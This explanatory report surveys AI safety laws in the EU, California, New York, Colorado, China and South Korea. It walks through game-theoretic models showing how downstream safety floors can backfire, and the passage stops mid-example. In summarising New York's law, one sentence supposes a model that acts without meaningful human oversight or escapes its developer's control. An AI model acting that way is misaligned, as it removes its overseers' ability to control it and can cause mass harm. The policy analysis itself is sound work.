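# AI safety rules across several jurisdictions and competing firms

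## Who makes AI safety rules, and which firms do they bind?

Several governments make AI safety rules, which are laws meant to limit the harm that AI systems cause. The European Union, China and South Korea have each adopted their own. The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, but states such as California, New York and Colorado have written rules. The companies bound by these rules compete with each other and sell in many jurisdictions at once. They often also depend on each other, since one company may build an AI model and another adapt it into a product. A rule that binds one company in one place can therefore change what a different company does elsewhere. Economists study such effects with formal models, which are simplified mathematical accounts of who chooses what, in which order and for what reward. The simplest one that treats building and adapting AI as separate businesses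 has one government, one company that builds and one that adapts.

### One chatbot, two firms, two countries

Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can write code, translate and discuss medicine. A company in Berlin pays for access to the model and builds a medical chatbot on it. The Berlin company writes the chatbot's instructions, connects it to a database of drug interactions, names it and sells it to patients in Germany and New York. The San Francisco company is the producer, a firm that builds a general-purpose AI model others adapt. The Berlin company is the deployer, a firm that adapts such a model and sells it for a particular use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats frequent adaptation to specialised uses as a normal feature of general-purpose AI.

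Only the producer can fix some faults. If a model will explain how to make a nerve agent to anyone who phrases the question cleverly, the fix is to change its training, which the deployer cannot do. The producer must also be the one to protect the model's weights, the billions of numbers that encode what it has learned, from theft. The deployer is the one to fix faults that depend on how and where the model is used. The producer does not know that a particular customer serves patients, that a German patient in an emergency should dial 112 and a New Yorker 911, or that complaints about one blood thinner have doubled since March.

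Both the producer and the deployer can help prevent wrong doses. The producer can make them rarer by using better medical training data, and the deployer can check every dose against a reference table before the patient sees it. Spending by either firm makes the product safer, so each has some reason to hope the other will pay.

A legal rule of thumb places the duty to prevent harm on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) applies this rule to AI legislation and adds that interventions nearer the producer tend to be blunter. For example, a producer that trains its chatbot's model to refuse all talk of overdoses protects a suicidal teenager but also obstructs a poisons unit, because both use the same model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reaches a similar position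 from the perspective of international policy, arguing that responsibility should depend on each actor's real control over models, interfaces and applications, and on its access to information.

The deployer did not train the model and may know little about where it fails. To address this, EU law requires a producer to give information to the firms that build on its model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, this information must cover the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, the requirements for integrating it and the data used to develop it.

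The statutes use these words differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a *deployer* under the EU's AI Act as an organisation that uses an AI system in its professional work. A clinic offering the chatbot to its patients would be a deployer in this sense, while the Berlin company is a "downstream provider". In New York's law, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to third parties, which is what the producer does. This report uses *producer* and *deployer* with the meanings given earlier, whatever the wording of a particular statute.

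A deployer can also become a producer by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on specialised data. Deployers often do this, but under the Commission's guidelines they take on a producer's duties only if the extra training uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than a medical start-up would use. Even above the threshold, the fine-tuner only has to document its own changes.

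### The legal tools and the economist's "floor"

Governments can use several kinds of rules to make AI safer. A minimum standard forbids the sale of products below a set level of safety. A disclosure rule requires a firm to publish information or give it to an authority. A testing rule requires a firm to look for specified dangers, for instance by attacking its own model. Liability lets injured people make a firm pay for harm, and a market ban keeps a kind of product or use off the market altogether.

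Formal models usually reduce these rules to a floor, the minimum safety level at which a firm may legally sell a product. Safety is represented as a number, so with a floor of 5, a product at 4 is illegal, while products at 5 and 9 are equally legal. An upstream floor applies to the producer's model and a downstream floor to the deployer's finished product. In the simplest versions, everyone can measure safety and every firm obeys the law.

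Some bans work much like a minimum standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. Systems intended for that purpose are illegal, but a general image generator that could foreseeably produce such images may stay on sale if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Because these safeguards are judged against the state of the art, the standard rises as the technology improves, unlike a fixed number.

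A testing rule sets a minimum level of safety only if it includes a pass mark. A disclosure rule doesn't set a minimum itself, but it can produce one indirectly. Under New York's statute (State Senate, *S. 8828*), the largest producers must publish a safety framework and face penalties for failing to follow it, so each producer in effect sets its own minimum. A producer may later lower that minimum if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within thirty days.

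Liability instead makes firms pay for harm and lets them choose their level of safety. Suppose a precaution costs the deployer €100,000 and removes a 1% chance of paying €20 million in damages. The expected saving is €200,000, so the firm takes the precaution. If the chance of paying is 0.1%, because few victims can prove what went wrong, the expected saving falls to €20,000. The firm then skips the precaution, which a floor would have required in both cases.

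### The rules as they stand in December 2026

The EU is the clearest example of a jurisdiction that regulates both layers. Its duties for producers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine producers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", though the producer may contest this. Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires producers of models with systemic risk to test them adversarially, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Open-source producers are exempt from some of the paperwork, but only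 for models below the 10^25 threshold. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to the compliance publisher RiskTemplate (2026).

According to the law firm Steptoe, the July 2026 amendments did not change the producers' duties but postponed those for "high-risk" products. If the Berlin company's chatbot counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, the AI Act's high-risk requirements begin only on 2 August 2028. A chatbot already on sale by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly. In the meantime, ordinary medical-device law and the Act's bans and transparency rules apply. For now, almost all the AI-specific minimum requirements for this product fall on the upstream producers.

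Who supervises an AI system also depends on whether the same firm makes the model it is built on. If so, the amended Act generally gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge. National authorities supervise the system if the model comes from a separate firm. Medical devices are among the exceptions, and national authorities supervise them in either case.

California and New York regulate only producers, and only very large ones. New York originally had its own test, which included training costs above $100 million, but replaced it with California's. Under the shared test, described in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a "frontier" model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Both states built on companies' existing practice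 of publishing safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, mostly by choice.

New York's law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes harm spread across many separate incidents, such as a chatbot giving slightly wrong doses to ten thousand New Yorkers, one by one. Producers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger. The largest must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, and they pay for the office that supervises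 them.

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required "reasonable care" against discrimination by high-risk AI. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The firm that builds a decision tool must document its uses and limits, while the organisation that uses the tool must notify the people affected, explain adverse outcomes within 30 days and offer human review on request. The law probably does not cover a chatbot that only discusses symptoms, but it would cover the same chatbot if an insurer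 used it to decide who gets treatment.

China has no single AI statute. In the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, legal researcher Xiaotong Sun describes a growing set of measures from several ministries on generative AI services, the labelling of synthetic content and ethics review. These measures mainly bind companies that offer a service to the public, so they apply to an AI producer mainly when it runs its own service. Local regulators have acted against services that failed to file with the authorities. South Korea's AI Basic Act, like the EU's AI Act, covers both producers and service providers, but its fines are too small to have much influence on a large company by themselves.

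| Law | Layer bound | Trigger | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Producer | About 10^23 FLOP; extra duties above 10^25 | Documentation, copyright policy; above 10^25, testing and risk reduction | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployer, and professional users | Listed uses such as hiring; AI in regulated products | Risk management, human oversight, assessment before sale | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
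| California SB 53 | Producer | Over 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety framework, transparency and incident reports | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Producer | Same as California | As California, plus registration and a 72-hour incident deadline | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer, and organisations that use its tool | Tool materially influences a consequential decision | Documentation, notice, explanation, human review | $20,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
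| China, several measures | Mainly the firm serving the public | Generative AI service open to the public in mainland China | Content and security duties, filing for influential services, labels | Orders to correct or suspend; fines under cybersecurity and data laws | 15 August 2023; labels from 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Producer and deployer | Generative or "high-impact" AI; safety duties from 10^26 FLOP | Notice to users, risk management | 30 million won, about $20,000 | 22 January 2026, with a grace period on fines of at least a year |

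Two of the six jurisdictions, New York and Colorado, therefore have laws that have passed but are not yet binding. When Colorado's law passed, a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still have delayed it. Colorado's penalty figure comes from *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026), a guide by the security vendor Bright Defense. California's comes from *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison of the two frontier laws by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

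The EU's compute threshold is lower than California's or New York's, so the EU presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, while the two states don't count it as a frontier model. The penalties differ even more. For a producer with $20 billion in annual revenue, New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is $600 million, or 3%. When the fine for breaking a rule is small, a firm that cares only about profit may choose to pay it. Formal models that assume perfect compliance therefore fit the EU's rules for producers better than they fit any American state law, though the EU's fines are only four months old.

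### Choices in sequence

AI safety rules take effect through a chain of decisions. Governments set minimum safety standards, producers decide how safe to make their models, deployers decide how much safety to add, and customers decide what to buy. Each party acts with some idea of what the next will do. The standard method for analyzing such a chain is backward induction, which starts with the last decision and works back to the first. A shared dinner is a simple example.

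Ana buys the ingredients, then Ben cooks. Ana spends 4 units of money and effort on good ingredients or 1 on cheap ones. Ben spends 3 on careful cooking or 1 on quick cooking. Both eat the same meal and value it equally.

| Ingredients | Cooking | Value of the meal to each | Left for Ana | Left for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Careful | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Good | Quick | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Cheap | Careful | 8 | 7 | 5 |
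| Cheap | Quick | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Ben moves last. If Ana buys good ingredients, he cooks quickly, because that gives him 8 rather than 7. If she buys cheap ones, he cooks carefully, because that gives him 5 rather than 2. Ana can predict this when she shops. She will get 5 if she buys good ingredients and 7 if she buys cheap ones, so she buys cheap ones and Ben makes up for them by cooking carefully.

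The result is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own choice. There is also a second equilibrium. Suppose Ben announces that he will cook quickly whatever Ana brings home. If she believes him, she buys good ingredients, because a payoff of 5 is better than 2, and then neither has a reason to change. But Ana knows that Ben wouldn't carry out his threat, because if she brought home cheap vegetables, he would do better to cook with care. The order of reasoning matters because backward induction rules out equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out.

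Ana's choice also creates an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision. She gains 2 by buying cheap ingredients, while Ben, who had no say in the shopping, loses 3. Together they end up with 12, when good ingredients and quick cooking would have given them 13. Externalities are the usual economic argument for regulation, and in AI they can affect people who never used the product. If the medical chatbot tells a man with tuberculosis that he has a cold, he can infect the passengers on his bus, and neither firm will take that harm into account unless the law makes them.

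### Why the problem crosses borders

Training a large model costs far more than serving one more customer in any country, so producers have good reason to sell the same model everywhere. Lawmakers have adapted to this. The amended AI Act, in the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), covers producers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are established. The Commission counts offering access through an interface, a download, a cloud service or someone else's app as placing a model on the market. New York's act covers frontier models that firms develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state. For the same model, the San Francisco producer, if it is large enough, must comply with California's rules because it works there, the EU's because the Berlin company sells in Germany, and, from January, New York's as well.

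Harm from AI can cross borders. A training decision in San Francisco can lead to a patient's injury in Munich, and a model with poor safeguards in one country can help someone attack a hospital's computers in another. This is an externality between governments. A government that considers only its own residents will ignore foreign victims when it decides how strict to be, so it may set a lower minimum standard than all the affected countries would choose together. One jurisdiction's rules can also benefit people elsewhere. If EU testing leads a company to fix a dangerous fault in the one model it sells worldwide, New Yorkers get a safer chatbot without any action by their own legislature. Such an effect of one jurisdiction's rule on product safety in another is called a spillover.

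Governments do not yet have many ways to deal with this jointly. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information available through August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, and one of the clearest gaps was in exchanging risk information across borders. A regulator in Berlin that discovers a fault in the chatbot may have no established way to tell its counterpart in Albany.

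## What does a safety rule do with one regulator, one producer and one deployer?

*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models AI safety regulation as a game with one regulator, one producer and one deployer. In this game, a minimum safety standard for the deployer's product can make that product less safe than it would be with no standard. Standards for both firms, set at the right levels, can make the product safer and raise both firms' profits.

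The game extends the same authors' *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), in which firms bargain over how to share revenue and then take turns improving a technology's performance. The earlier game had no regulator, and the firms could improve only performance. The newer one adds safety as a second quality and lets a regulator set minimum levels for it.

### How the game works

The regulator moves first and announces an upstream floor, θ_G, and a downstream floor, θ_D, where G and D stand for "generalist" and "domain specialist", the paper's terms for the producer and the deployer. The producer then either pays to bring its model to some level of safety or abstains, which means staying out of the market. The deployer sees the model and either pays to make it safer or abstains. If both take part, they sell the product, and the producer gets a fraction δ of the revenue (the revenue share) while the deployer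 keeps 1 − δ. If either abstains, both get nothing.

Costs are quadratic, so twice as much safety costs four times as much. Each firm pays only for its own part. Revenue grows linearly with safety, because customers in the game pay more for a safer product.

Without performance, the game is simple enough to solve by hand. Let β₀ be the safety of the producer's model and β₁ the safety of the finished product. With every cost and revenue parameter set to 1, the profits are:

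Producer's profit = δβ₁ − β₀²

Deployer's profit = (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose the firms split revenue equally (δ = 0.5) and there are no floors. Backward induction starts with the deployer. Each unit of safety it adds brings it half a unit of revenue. Once it has added x, further safety costs 2x per unit, so it stops at x = 0.25, where 2x = 0.5. It adds this amount whether the producer's model is good or bad. The producer faces the same trade-off and also invests 0.25. The finished product has a safety of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875. These numbers have no real-world unit, and only the comparisons between them matter.

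### When a downstream floor backfires

Now suppose the regulator sets a downstream floor of 0.49. The product already reaches 0.5, but the floor still changes what happens if the producer does less.

Without the floor, if the producer invests nothing, the deployer still adds only its usual 0.25, so the product ends up at 0.25. The producer then earns 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it gets by investing. With the floor, if the producer invests nothing, the deployer must bring the product to 0.49 by itself or leave the market. Staying earns it 0.5 × 0.49 − 0.49² = 0.0049, which is barely above zero but enough to keep it in the market. The producer earns 0.245 without spending anything, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

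Here the safety rule backfires, meaning it leaves the product less safe than it would be with no rule. In the dinner example, Ben made up for Ana's cheap ingredients because he preferred a decent meal. The deployer would not make up for a poor model voluntarily, but the law requires it to, and the producer takes advantage of that.

A producer that invests nothing earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 when the floor is above 0.375. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore reduce safety, and the drop is largest at the bottom of that range, where safety falls by a quarter. Floors below 0.375 have no effect. A floor of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety, because it requires the product to be at least as safe as it was before.

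"Weak" means weak relative to what the firms would do without the rule, which no regulator can observe directly. A regulator could set a floor in the harmful range by basing it on current industry practice and making it slightly lower, so that most products pass. California and New York built their laws on existing practice, but those laws bind producers, so this mechanism doesn't apply. The Berlin company's chatbot is a less clear case, because ordinary medical-device law already acts as a downstream floor. Whether that floor is weak depends on how much safety the two firms would have chosen without it.

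The table compares several rules, all with an equal revenue split.

| Rule | Producer invests | Deployer adds | Final safety | Producer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream floor of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Downstream floor of 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.4142 | 0 |
| Upstream floor of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
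| Upstream floor of 0.5 and downstream floor of 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

A strict downstream floor raises safety, but with a floor of 1, the producer invests only enough to stop the deployer from leaving, and the deployer loses its whole profit. With an upstream floor, the deployer still adds its usual 0.25 on top of a better model, so the product improves, the deployer's profit rises and the producer's falls. Laufer and colleagues find that regulation never backfires when it targets only the producer.

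### Why both firms can gain from a rule

With an upstream floor of 0.5 and a downstream floor of 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The rise in profit seems odd at first, because the floors only remove options and the firms could have chosen the same investments without them.

The order of moves stopped them. Suppose the two firms meet beforehand and each promises to invest 0.5. The producer invests 0.5 as promised and hands over the model. The deployer would now earn 0.25 by keeping its own promise, but 0.3125 by investing only 0.25, so it invests 0.25. The producer, which has already spent its money, ends up with 0.125. Because the producer can foresee this, it never invests 0.5, and both firms go back to investing 0.25 each.

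Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue it brings in. Both would be better off if both did more, but neither gains by doing more alone, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. A legal floor solves this by acting as a commitment device, something that makes a promise binding. The deployer can no longer cut back at the last moment, so the producer can safely invest more. Laufer and colleagues point out that both firms would be willing to pay for such a rule, as long as it cost less than their combined gain.

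In the game, the firms can agree only on how to split revenue. If they could also sign a contract setting how much safety the deployer must add, and a court could measure that safety and punish a breach, they would not need the regulator to make the commitment binding. The case for regulation as a commitment device is therefore strongest where safety work is hard to specify in a contract but an official inspector can still check it. Such cases may be rare, since whatever makes safety hard for a court to measure often makes it hard for an inspector too.

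### How general the results are

Neither result depends on the particular numbers above. If the producer makes only a small cut, from 0.25 to 0.23, under a floor of 0.49, the deployer must bring the product to 0.49 instead of the 0.48 it would normally choose. The product loses only 0.01 of the 0.02 that the producer cut, and the producer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.1921. At the unregulated optimum, a small cut saves a firm about as much as it loses in revenue, so the cut becomes profitable when another firm must make up part of it. The same reasoning works for any positive costs and any revenue share strictly between 0 and 1.

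The revenue share does affect how wide the range of harmful floors is. If the producer gets 20% of the revenue, it invests only 0.1 when unregulated and has little to withdraw, so only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire. If it gets 80%, it invests 0.4 when unregulated, and the harmful range runs from about 0.30 to 0.5.

In the full game of Laufer and colleagues, each firm chooses how much performance and how much safety to pay for. An interaction term in the costs describes how work on one affects the cost of the other. If the term is negative, work on one makes the other cheaper, as when better training data makes a medical model both more useful and less prone to error. If it is positive, work on one makes the other more expensive, and if it is zero, the costs are separate.

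The backfiring theorem covers every game of this kind in which the interaction term is low enough that unregulated firms would pay for some of both qualities. For each firm, the condition is

c_αβ < min( √(c_αα c_ββ), c_αα r_β / r_α, c_ββ r_α / r_β )

where c_αα and c_ββ are the costs of performance and safety on their own, c_αβ is the interaction term, and r_α and r_β are what customers pay for each quality. With all the other parameters at 1, this means only that c_αβ must be below 1. Separate costs always meet the condition, and so do costs that reduce each other. Whenever it holds, some downstream floor just below the unregulated level of final safety will backfire. (The published formula places the floor just below the producer's own investment instead. This looks like a slip, because the proof needs a floor near final safety, and in the safety-only example a floor of 0.24 changes nothing.)

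A second theorem gives conditions under which safety floors raise both firms' profits. The upstream floor is slightly above the producer's unregulated investment, and the downstream floor is above unregulated final safety by twice as much, so each firm must do a little extra. In the safety-only example, floors of 0.26 and 0.52 raise each firm's profit from 0.1875 to 0.1924. Each firm's own extra effort barely changes its profit, but the other firm's extra effort increases it. The condition is stricter here, because the interaction term must not be strongly negative either. If safety and performance help each other a great deal, the market may already reward joint investment well enough that forcing both firms to do more no longer raises their profits, though it would still make the product safer.

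These theorems establish that harmful and helpful floors exist, but not how common either kind is. Laufer and colleagues solved the two-quality game for 105,651 pairs of floors, with separate costs, all parameters at 1 and an equal revenue split. They found one region of floors that backfire, another that leaves both firms better off, and a third so strict that the firms abstain. Because the costs are separate, the backfiring range for a downstream floor alone is the same as in the safety-only version. The deployer is less exposed, though. At a floor of 0.49 it still earns 0.1924, nearly all of it from performance, compared with 0.0049 in the safety-only version.

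### Why a better revenue split doesn't solve the problem

If the producer is taking advantage of the deployer, the deployer might ask for a larger share of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues tested this by letting the firms bargain over the revenue share δ after the regulator announces the floors but before either firm invests. They solved the game for 98 values of δ at each of 507 pairs of floors, or 49,686 games in total. For each pair, they then found the share the firms would agree on under three standard bargaining rules, which maximise the sum of the two profits, their product, or the smaller of the two. Under all three rules, at least one pair of floors backfired.

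The revenue share divides the money and also determines how much each firm gains from its own safety work. A larger share for the producer encourages the producer to do more safety work and the deployer to do less. No split can give both firms the full benefit of their work, because the shares must add up to 1.

In the safety-only example with a floor of 0.49, the split that maximises joint profit gives the producer 87.75% of the revenue. Each firm then does half of the safety work, the product just meets the floor, and joint profit is about 0.370. Joint profit would be higher, at 0.375, if the firms kept the equal split and invested 0.25 each as before, but under that split the producer would now invest nothing.

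When the firms bargain to maximise joint profit, the harmful range in this example shrinks from 0.375–0.5 to roughly 0.44–0.5. In the 49,686 games, only a narrow set of floors backfired, and these reduced safety modestly, while a wider set made both firms better off. A regulator worried about backfiring should therefore weigh a fairly small possible loss against a larger possible gain from regulating both layers.

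### Comparisons from outside AI

Laufer and colleagues note that AI regulation has so far produced few cases to observe, so they offer comparisons from other fields. The closest is Amazon's use of delivery contractors. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving these firms, which worked under strict financial and management policies set by Amazon. Amazon denies liability and argues that the contractors are responsible. As in the game, a large upstream company shapes the work while the legal duty rests on a smaller firm downstream. However, the comparison doesn't show that the duty backfired by making deliveries more dangerous than they would have been without it.

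The early internet offers another example of a legal duty that reduces effort. In the 1990s, US courts held the online service Prodigy liable for users' posts because it moderated them, while its rival CompuServe escaped liability because it did not. Congress passed Section 230, which shields online services from such claims, partly out of concern that these rulings would discourage moderation. The courts in effect penalised Prodigy for moderating, whereas a downstream floor reduces a producer's effort by letting it rely on someone else's work.

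### What happens if the assumptions fail

Both results assume that customers pay for safety. If they care only about performance, and costs are separate, unregulated firms invest nothing in safety. A floor then cannot backfire, because there is no existing safety to erode, and any floor that the firms can afford makes the product safer. The gain in profits also disappears, because extra safety no longer brings in revenue. Whether customers pay for safety depends on the risk. Patients notice wrong doses and may pay for a chatbot that avoids them. They are much less likely to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. For that kind of harm, a weak downstream floor is unlikely to backfire, but firms are also unlikely to welcome regulation as a way to raise profits.

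Perfect enforcement matters more for the good result than for the bad one. Suppose a firm can break a floor and risk a fine. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a downstream floor of 0.49, an expected fine of 0.001, or 0.4% of the deployer's unregulated revenue, is enough to make the rule backfire. The producer cuts its investment to about 0.21, complying is just worthwhile for the deployer, and the product ends up at 0.49.

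The floors that double safety need far heavier penalties. The deployer would break its floor of 1 unless it expected a fine of at least 0.0625, an eighth of its revenue. The producer has an even stronger incentive to underinvest. If it expects the deployer to reach 1 regardless, it can cut its own investment from 0.5 to 0.29 and gain 0.164, about a third of its revenue from the product. These percentages are not estimates for real firms, but New York's maximum fine for a first violation is thousands of times smaller as a share of a large producer's revenue. A government with weak penalties could therefore see its safety rule backfire without getting the benefits.

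The game also treats safety as a single number to which both firms contribute in the same way. Some real faults fit this description, such as wrong doses that either firm can help prevent, but others don't. Laufer writes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that a company that builds clinical software cannot easily identify the vulnerabilities it inherits from the base model. If a downstream floor covers a fault that the deployer cannot fix at all, the producer must fix it or lose the sale. If the floor covers only the deployer's own kind of safety work, the producer's incentives don't change. In both cases the floor no longer backfires, but the commitment result can survive because each firm still benefits from the other's work.

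Total safety can also rise while one kind of protection weakens. Under a downstream floor of 0.6, total safety in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so by definition the rule has not backfired, and a regulator that measured only the finished chatbot would record an improvement. But the producer's investment falls from 0.25 to about 0.05. If that investment included protection against theft of the model's weights, which no deployer can replace, the public may face a higher risk of a rare catastrophe in return for fewer everyday errors.

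The deployer in the game can add to the producer's safety work but never undo it, although real deployers can. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, notes in a footnote that fine-tuning a model for performance can degrade its safety, especially when the producer has released the weights. Suppose fine-tuning destroys half of whatever safety the producer built in. An upstream floor of 0.5 then yields a finished product at 0.5, instead of 0.75 as in the original game. The range of downstream floors that backfire also shrinks, to about 0.28–0.31, because the producer contributed less to begin with. The claim that upstream floors never backfire still holds if the deployer always destroys the same fraction, but it could fail if stricter safeguards led deployers to strip out more of them. A downstream floor would then also serve as a check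 on what the deployer removed, a use that the original game leaves out.

Laufer and colleagues describe their findings as existence results, so the game is not a forecast. They also warn against using the findings to choose between tools such as taxes and liability. The game does show that when a regulator judges a rule for one firm, it must consider how the other will respond.

### One of each

The game's formal results also assume a single deployer, a single producer and a single regulator. Laufer and colleagues illustrate a case with three deployers, in health care, law and finance, where one weak downstream floor lowers safety in all three fields. But these deployers serve different customers and don't compete. Laufer and colleagues leave open how competition would change the results, but note that this would depend on whether the producer charges each deployer a share of revenue, a fixed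 price or a price that varies by field. Another model, in which deployers compete, gives a contrary result.

The paper suggests that competition between producers could plausibly reduce backfiring, because deployers would prefer suppliers that had already invested enough in safety. A producer that cut its safety investment to zero would risk losing its customers. Producers might also specialise, with one serving fields that value safety and another fields that value performance, or merge with a deployer so that one company bears both sets of costs. The paper offers these ideas as directions for research and proves none of them.

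The published game has one market and one pair of floors, but the San Francisco producer sells the same model to deployers who face different floors in different places. It has to decide how safe to make that model before any of them begins work. A fuller game would let firms choose where to operate, because some may choose their headquarters for its favourable rules and regulators may compete to attract them.

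## What changes when several deployers compete?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market with one producer and several competing deployers. In this model, a weak safety floor on the deployers does no harm, and competition leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. The result on weak floors contradicts that of Laufer and colleagues, who find that such floors backfire in a game with a single deployer, but competition does not explain the difference.

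### How the model works

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use an AI chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves labour, but it may give someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which costs the agency money or reputation. The producer and the agencies can all make such accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training. They decide in this order:

1. The producer chooses how much safety data to collect, which benefits every agency.
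2. The producer bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency chooses how much safety data to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies choose how much to sell.

The last step is Cournot competition, a standard model in which firms choose their quantities at the same time and prices settle where customers buy everything on offer. An agency that sells more lowers its own price and its rivals' prices. The effect on rivals depends on how substitutable the products are, measured by γ, which is close to 0 if customers see them as unrelated and close to 1 if customers see them as interchangeable.

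The producer bargains with each agency separately. Each pair divides the gain from its own deal and treats all the other deals as settled, an approach economists call Nash-in-Nash. The gain is what the agency earns with the model minus what it would earn without it. The producer's bargaining power, φ, determines the producer's share of this gain.

If the producer collects n units of data and an agency adds k, the safety level of that agency's chatbot is k + n^ρ. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data are less useful for travel than the agency's own. The agency's cost per customer is

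a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the accident cost that more data can reduce, and β describes how quickly it falls. Every unit of data costs the agency the same amount, λ, but prevents fewer accidents than the one before. The agency therefore adds data until its chatbot reaches a target level of safety, and then stops:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here A measures how strongly the agency's profit responds to its cost per customer. If the producer's data already reach the target, the agency adds nothing. The formula is an approximation that holds only if the chatbot changes costs slightly and no agency can use it to drive out its rivals.

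### Why competitors spend more than suits the industry

Suppose two agencies each serve 20,000 customers at a price of €70 and a cost of €50, with γ = 0.5. For €200,000, either agency can train its chatbot well enough to cut its cost per customer by €10. With Tsoy's demand curve, the yearly profits are:

| Who pays for safety training | First agency's profit | Second agency's profit |
|---|---|---|
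| Neither | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Only the first | €442,000 | €348,000 |
| Both | €376,000 | €376,000 |

Each agency does better by paying, whatever the other does, because lower costs let it take customers from its rival. When both pay, neither takes any customers and both end up poorer. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here it makes the product safer. Customers also gain because the price falls to €64. Their gain is worth about €264,000, more than the €48,000 the agencies lose together.

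Tsoy proves that the deployers' target is always above the level that would maximise industry profit. With γ = 0.5 and β = 1, it is about 15% higher with two deployers and twice as high with ten. The target still falls by a third between two deployers and ten, because each one sells less and so gains less from a lower cost per customer. The gap widens because the profit-maximising level falls faster, so a wider gap does not mean that more competition makes products safer. Final safety rises again only if there are so many deployers that the producer, whose data serve all of them, finds it worthwhile to go beyond their target.

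When customers' gains count as well as profits, two competing deployers always aim too low. A group of m deployers aims too high only if γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2, which for ten deployers means a γ above about 0.42. This measure still leaves out injuries that no firm pays for. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only everyday errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. So "too high" means too expensive for the firms and their customers, and the result is no reason to think that firms spend too much on preventing a cyberattack or an epidemic.

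### Why the producer spends too little, and what floors do

The producer has the opposite problem. Suppose four agencies each have a safety target of 9. A unit of data costs an agency 4 and the producer 1. Since ρ is 0.5, 16 units of the producer's data add 4 to every chatbot's safety. If the producer and the agencies have equal bargaining power and the fee is a fixed sum, the producer collects 16 units and each agency makes up the remaining 5.

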